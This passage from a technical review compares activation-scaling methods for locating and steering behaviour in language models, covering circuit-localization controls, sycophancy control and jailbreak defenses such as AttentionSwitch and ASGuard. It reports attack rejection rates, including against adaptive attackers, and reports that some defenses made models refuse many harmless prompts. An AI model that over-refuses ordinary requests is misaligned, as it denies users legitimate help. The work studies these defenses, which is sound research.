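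Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, gave further evidence of this problem by comparing selected attention heads with random ones. They selected the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding simple steering vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same at 16 random heads worked much worse. The gap largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set. The random heads then did about as well as the selected ones, and both nearly matched an edit to all heads. The gap with simple vectors is therefore not good evidence that the selected heads are special. Of 24 random heads tested singly, five were also as effective as editing all heads.

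This result raises a concern about ActivScalar, which also uses training to find an intervention that works. But the edits in both studies could introduce new content. Wang and Veitch learned a new direction for each head, while a scalar can only rescale what an activation already contains. A successful scalar is therefore better evidence that the activation is relevant to the answer than a successful steering vector is.

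It is still weak evidence that other components matter less. In the two-component example, changing either component flipped the answer, and only the ℓ1 penalty favoured B. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same kind of ambiguity in small networks, where several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly.

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) provide the most relevant evidence from larger models. They learned a multiplier, or gate, between 0 and 1 for every attention head in four Llama 3 models, and repeated the training with 10 random seeds. They trained each set of gates once with a penalty that pushed them open and once with a penalty that pushed them shut. A gate that stays open despite the second penalty marks a head that helps with the task. Switching heads off had the effects that the gates predicted, but the heads identified as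 necessary often differed between runs. On syntax tasks, around 70% of heads counted as helpful in at least one run, but only about 1% in all ten. Mathematics gave steadier results, with 18% to 38% of heads helpful in every run. Many different sets of gates can therefore correctly predict the effects of switching heads off.

Learned masks tend to give small circuits, but a small circuit is not necessarily the only one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that learned masks gave much smaller circuits than pruning by attribution scores at every level of performance tested.

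### Controls that would help

The easiest missing control is to train the scalars many times, with different starting values and samples of prompts, to see which points are important in every run. The prompts should include several templates, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes evidence that different IOI templates give systematically different circuits even within one model.

A random-location control would keep only the points with the largest scalars and retrain the scalars there, then do the same with equally many random points matched for layer, site and token position. *RESCUE* (2026), which repairs model errors by training a small circuit, includes a similar comparison, in which ten random masks go through the same training as the chosen one. If random points flipped the answer just as well, with equally small scalars and equal faithfulness, the map would be weak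 evidence of a location. Training scalars everywhere except at the selected points would test whether those points are necessary.

A random control can show that a component affects the output, but not that it carries information about the particular input. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero, which cut the model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other countries also did almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. Yavuz therefore found no sign that the neurons carried information about the particular country. A scalar on such a nearly constant activation acts like a fixed steering vector, so ActivScalar maps need the same substitution test.

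None of these controls shows whether a map is correct. Checking that requires a model whose circuit is already known. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, includes such a test, InterpBench. The mask-based methods that *MIB* covers often use a KL divergence and an ℓ1 penalty, as ActivScalar does, so scoring the learned scalars the same way would be a natural next step.

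## Tests of scaling on larger chat models

Nobody appears to have rerun ActivScalar on a chat model (a model trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation). Later work on steering tends to cite the method in passing. For example, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists activation scaling as an alternative to adding vectors but uses vector addition.

The evidence from larger models therefore comes from methods related to ActivScalar. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rescales activations to control sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) and *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defend against jailbreaks, prompts written to get harmful answers past a model's safety training. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*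 (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AUSteer, which rescales single entries of activation vectors to improve reasoning and reduce toxic text.

| Method | What one multiplier acts on | Multiplier | How researchers set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActivScalar | one activation vector at one token position | fixed | training on pairs of answers |
| PCA-guided scaling | a group of directions in the residual stream | fixed | by hand |
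| AttentionSwitch | one attention head's whole output | depends on the input | training on refusals and normal replies |
| ASGuard | one dimension of a head's output | fixed | training on refusals |
| AUSteer | one dimension of an attention or MLP activation | fixed | counting over contrasting examples |

The four newer methods all work on prompts of any length because none of them ties a multiplier to a token position. They are also designed to change what the model writes or which option it picks, whereas Stoehr and colleagues compared the logits of two tokens.

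### Scaling compared with adding a vector

Chen and colleagues started with 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts in which a user favours one option. Both prompts in a pair end with "Answer: (A)", but in one, option A is the user's choice, and in the other, it is the option the model picks without a user opinion. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They kept the top 100 directions for two models and the top 150 for the third.

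While the model runs, they take the residual stream after one layer, subtract a fixed mean μ, and split the remainder into p, the part along the chosen directions, and r, everything else. The rest of the model receives

μ + β²p + βr

Here β = 1 leaves the model unchanged. Since β²p + βr = β(βp + r), the method scales the whole centred stream by β, much like a scalar on residPost, and then scales the sycophancy-related part by β again.

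They tested six values of β, from 0.5 to 1.8, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B with three datasets. The rank correlation between β and the rate of honest answers, which is 1 if honesty rises at every step, averaged +0.92 over the nine combinations of model and dataset. For contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt, it averaged −0.12. The best alternative, putting a few worked examples in the prompt, averaged +0.46.

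Scaling and CAA differ much less in the size of their effects. At its most effective setting, scaling reduced sycophancy by 15.4 percentage points on average, and CAA by 13.2. The −0.12 is also an average of effects with opposite signs. On a dataset of claims about language tasks, adding the vector at strength 120 cut Gemma's honesty from 39.0% to 13.4% but raised Qwen's slightly, from 25.6% to 26.8%. Such effects cancel out in the average, even if they are fairly regular within one model. CAA's problem here is partly that the direction of its effect is hard to predict. This fits the finding, cited in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), that steering vectors are often unreliable or even counterproductive.

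It is unclear how much of the +0.92 comes from scaling itself. Chen and colleagues did not test fully uniform scaling, and the closest variant, which scales p by β to the power 1.5 and r by β, reached only +0.32. Raising the first exponent to 2.5 gave +0.14, and using a less suitable layer gave +0.18. These large drops suggest that the smooth control depends on a particular combination of settings. The same settings did carry over to free-form answers, with an average correlation of +0.94, though each configuration had only 30 examples.

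It is also unclear why a larger β should make models more honest. The formula does not identify which end of a direction is honest, so if p points towards agreeing with the user, a β above 1 still lengthens it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method by its observed effect without claiming a mechanism.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) avoids this problem by setting a value directly. The paper shares four authors with ActivScalar and studies a conflict like the one in CCC, where the prompt contradicts what the model learned. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow or ignore the context as instructed. The fine-tuned model answered 95% of questions correctly under both instructions.

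They then removed the instruction and looked for a single direction in the residual stream that could replace it. If u is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the intervention after layer 16 is

h − (u · h)u + cu

This replaces h's value along u with c. Setting c to 6 made the model follow the context, and −6 made it answer from memory. The model got 83% of questions right both from context and from memory, although the intervention changed only one direction in one layer. The same direction gave 73% in the instruct model without fine-tuning, far above what that model achieved with written instructions. It failed completely in the base model unless the prompt included examples. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. The method worked better when the model could copy its answer from the context than when it had to reason with the context.

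A fixed scalar along u could not generally have the same effect. Suppose u · h is 2 for one prompt and −2 for another. Multiplying by −3 gives −6 and 6, so the same scalar makes the model use its memory in one case and the context in the other.

Two other studies compare scaling and addition within the same framework, with conflicting results. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, trained multipliers and additive offsets for attention heads, using 200 examples per task on 7B and 8B chat models. The offsets consistently improved performance more than the multipliers. The best version used both, with a separate switch for each operation on each head, set during training. Feng and colleagues found that scaling worked better on Gemma-2-9B. Scaling selected dimensions raised average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics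 datasets from 78.21% to 83.96%, while adding a fixed vector at the same dimensions raised it to 82.05%.

The difference may be due to how the added vectors were obtained. Feng and colleagues averaged activation differences, as in CAA, while Lai and colleagues trained their offsets on the task. In the comparison on CCC, SteerVec's trained vectors also flipped answers more reliably than ActivScalar. So far, scaling has done better than averaged vectors and worse than trained ones, but there are only four comparisons, and their designs are quite different.

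### Fixed and input-dependent scalars

AttentionSwitch is the closest of these methods to DynScalar, which computes each scalar from the activation it rescales. AttentionSwitch uses the head's query q instead, the vector that determines which tokens the head attends to. The multiplier for the head's output is

exp[λ g(q · w/√d + b)]

where w is a learned vector, b a learned offset, d the number of entries in q, g a nonlinear function, and λ a limit on the strength. An exponential is always positive, so AttentionSwitch can strengthen or weaken a head but never reverse it. It acts only while the model reads the prompt.

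In the main low-data test, Obidov and colleagues trained on 15 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 15 harmless prompts paired with the model's normal replies. They compared the full method with a version that learns one fixed multiplier per head, and tested both on 2,115 new harmful prompts.

| Share of attacks rejected | No defence | Fixed scalars | Input-dependent scalars |
|---|---|---|---|
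| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.47% | 98.11% | 99.57% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.70% | 73.66% | 92.10% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 43.22% | 56.26% | 91.58% |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.83% | 90.07% | 99.76% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.82% | 96.22% | 99.86% |
| Average | 71.21% | 82.87% | 96.58% |

Fixed scalars raise the refusal rate on attacks by 10 to 13 percentage points in every model. This gain is nearly enough for Llama, but OpenChat still complies with almost half of the attacks. The gain is probably limited because a fixed scalar changes the model in the same way for harmful and harmless prompts, so a change strong enough to force refusals would also spoil normal replies, which the training penalises. Both versions passed about the same share of harmless prompts (97.6% and 97.7%).

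The two versions also differ in their number of parameters, as ActivScalar and DynScalar do. The input-dependent version learns a vector and an offset for each head, while the fixed version learns a single number. Some of the gain could therefore come from the extra parameters.

The full method was less effective against attackers who could adapt their prompts to the defended model, rejecting 85.2% of their attacks on average, compared with about 59% for the undefended models.

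As Park and colleagues point out, developers can multiply fixed scalars into the model's weights, so they add no computation at run time. Input-dependent scalars need a small calculation for every prompt. With AttentionSwitch, the average response time per sample was 202 milliseconds, compared with 197 without the defence.

Input dependence can help methods that add vectors too. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a small classifier at each layer to estimate how strongly an activation resembles those from unwanted text. Its output, a number s between 0 and 1, sets the strength of an existing steering method:

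(1 − s) × original activation + s × steered activation

Adapting the steering strength to each input reduced toxic text with less damage to the model's other abilities than steering every input equally. This method scales the intervention rather than the activation, so its benefit isn't evidence that scaling activations works better than adding to them.

### How many heads to scale

ActivScalar's minimality term rewards interventions in few places, but the AttentionSwitch results suggest that intervening in more places sometimes works better. Obidov and colleagues varied the share of heads they scaled and trained on 30, 60 or 120 examples. Averaged over the three training sizes, the share of attacks rejected rose from 81.70% when they scaled 1% of heads to 98.11% when they scaled 20%. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, those percentages correspond to about 10 and 205 heads. The share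 of harmless prompts that passed fell only slightly, from 98.49% to 97.24%.

Rejection rates were highest when scaling 20% to 30% of heads and declined when scaling more. With 30 training examples, scaling every head gave 92.26%, compared with 96.58% for scaling 20%. Some sparsity therefore helps even when the scalars aren't needed to explain the model, perhaps because it limits overfitting.

The choice of heads also mattered. AttentionSwitch learns which heads to scale together with their multipliers. When Obidov and colleagues instead chose the heads in advance with ASGuard's procedure, the average rejection rate fell to 94.73%. The best heads to scale therefore depend partly on the intervention, which is another reason to be cautious about reading a map of scalars as a map of where the model performs a given function.

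### Whole heads or single dimensions

ActivScalar rescales a whole activation vector by one number, which makes sense if the vector's entries work together. Feng and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. In one attention head in layer 27, they steered every fourth dimension, one at a time. Some raised accuracy, some lowered it and others had no effect. Steering the best single dimension gave 74.53% accuracy, compared with 70.52% for the unmodified model and 73.70% for SADI, a method that steers whole heads. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

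This can happen because each dimension of a head's output multiplies its own column of a weight matrix, and the head adds the sum of these scaled columns to the residual stream. Different columns favour different tokens. If one dimension contributes +3 to the logit difference and another −2, doubling the whole head raises the difference by only 1, while doubling the first dimension alone raises it by 3.

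The lead of 0.83 percentage points is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from the best of about 32 dimensions that Feng and colleagues tried. In their example, scaling this dimension promotes "yes" on a question whose answer is "yes". Most BoolQ answers are "yes", so a dimension that pushes the model towards that word could raise accuracy without helping the model understand the questions better.

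The full AUSteer method gives stronger evidence because it chooses dimensions without trying each one on the test. It takes pairs of good and bad responses and counts how often a dimension's activation is higher for the good one. AUSteer changes at most 100 dimensions and scales those with the most consistent difference most strongly. On Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy is 78.21% for the unmodified model, 79.08% with randomly chosen dimensions, and 83.96% with AUSteer's dimensions. This comparison supports the claim that the choice of dimensions matters, and the ActivScalar maps lack this kind of random-location control.

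Obidov and colleagues found that one scalar per head worked slightly better than one per dimension. The two versions rejected nearly the same share of attacks, 96.57% and 96.21%. But the per-head version passed more harmless prompts, 97.68% against 95.88%, and refused fewer prompts that only sound harmful, 10.08% against 12.72%.

These results need not conflict. AUSteer changes only a few dimensions, while the per-dimension version of AttentionSwitch learns a multiplier for every dimension of every selected head from only 30 examples. A head can contain both helpful and harmful dimensions even if 30 examples are too few to tell them apart reliably. Scaling only a few dimensions per head in AttentionSwitch would test this explanation. The tasks also differ, since refusing a request may depend on a head's output as a whole, while choosing between "yes" and "no" may not.

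### Side effects

ASGuard shows the risk of side effects most clearly. Park and colleagues identified attention heads linked to one kind of jailbreak, then trained a separate multiplier for each dimension of those heads. The full method then fine-tunes the model with the multipliers in place and removes them afterward, but Park and colleagues also tested scaling alone.

| Before → after scaling alone | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU score |
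|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 13% | 28.9% → 66.2% | 68.2 → 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 37% | 12.9% → 42.6% | 74.2 → 73.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 26% | 70.5% → 72.4% | 72.2 → 50.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 17% | 43.5% → 48.8% | 60.5 → 59.5 |

The harmless prompts come from a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so refusal rates are high even without the defence. On Llama and Qwen, much of the apparent gain in safety comes with a general tendency to refuse. Gemma instead loses 22 points in general knowledge, with little change in refusals. Changing a few heads can therefore have a large effect on the model.

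The training objective probably explains part of this. Park and colleagues trained the multipliers only to produce refusals to harmful prompts, with no term for keeping other behaviour unchanged. ActivScalar includes a faithfulness term for this purpose, and AttentionSwitch trains on normal replies to harmless prompts. ASGuard's later fine-tuning brought MMLU back to no more than 0.2 points below the original in all four models, but it did not undo the extra refusals, which stayed at 66.8% on Llama and rose to 88.0% on Gemma.

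AttentionSwitch had milder side effects, though they were measured on different benchmarks. With 30 training examples, the average MMLU score was 57.72, compared with 57.68 for the undefended models, and refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 8.6% to 10.1%. With 120 examples, the average refusal rate on those prompts reached 13.0%, and the rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 14.0%, up from 7.6%.
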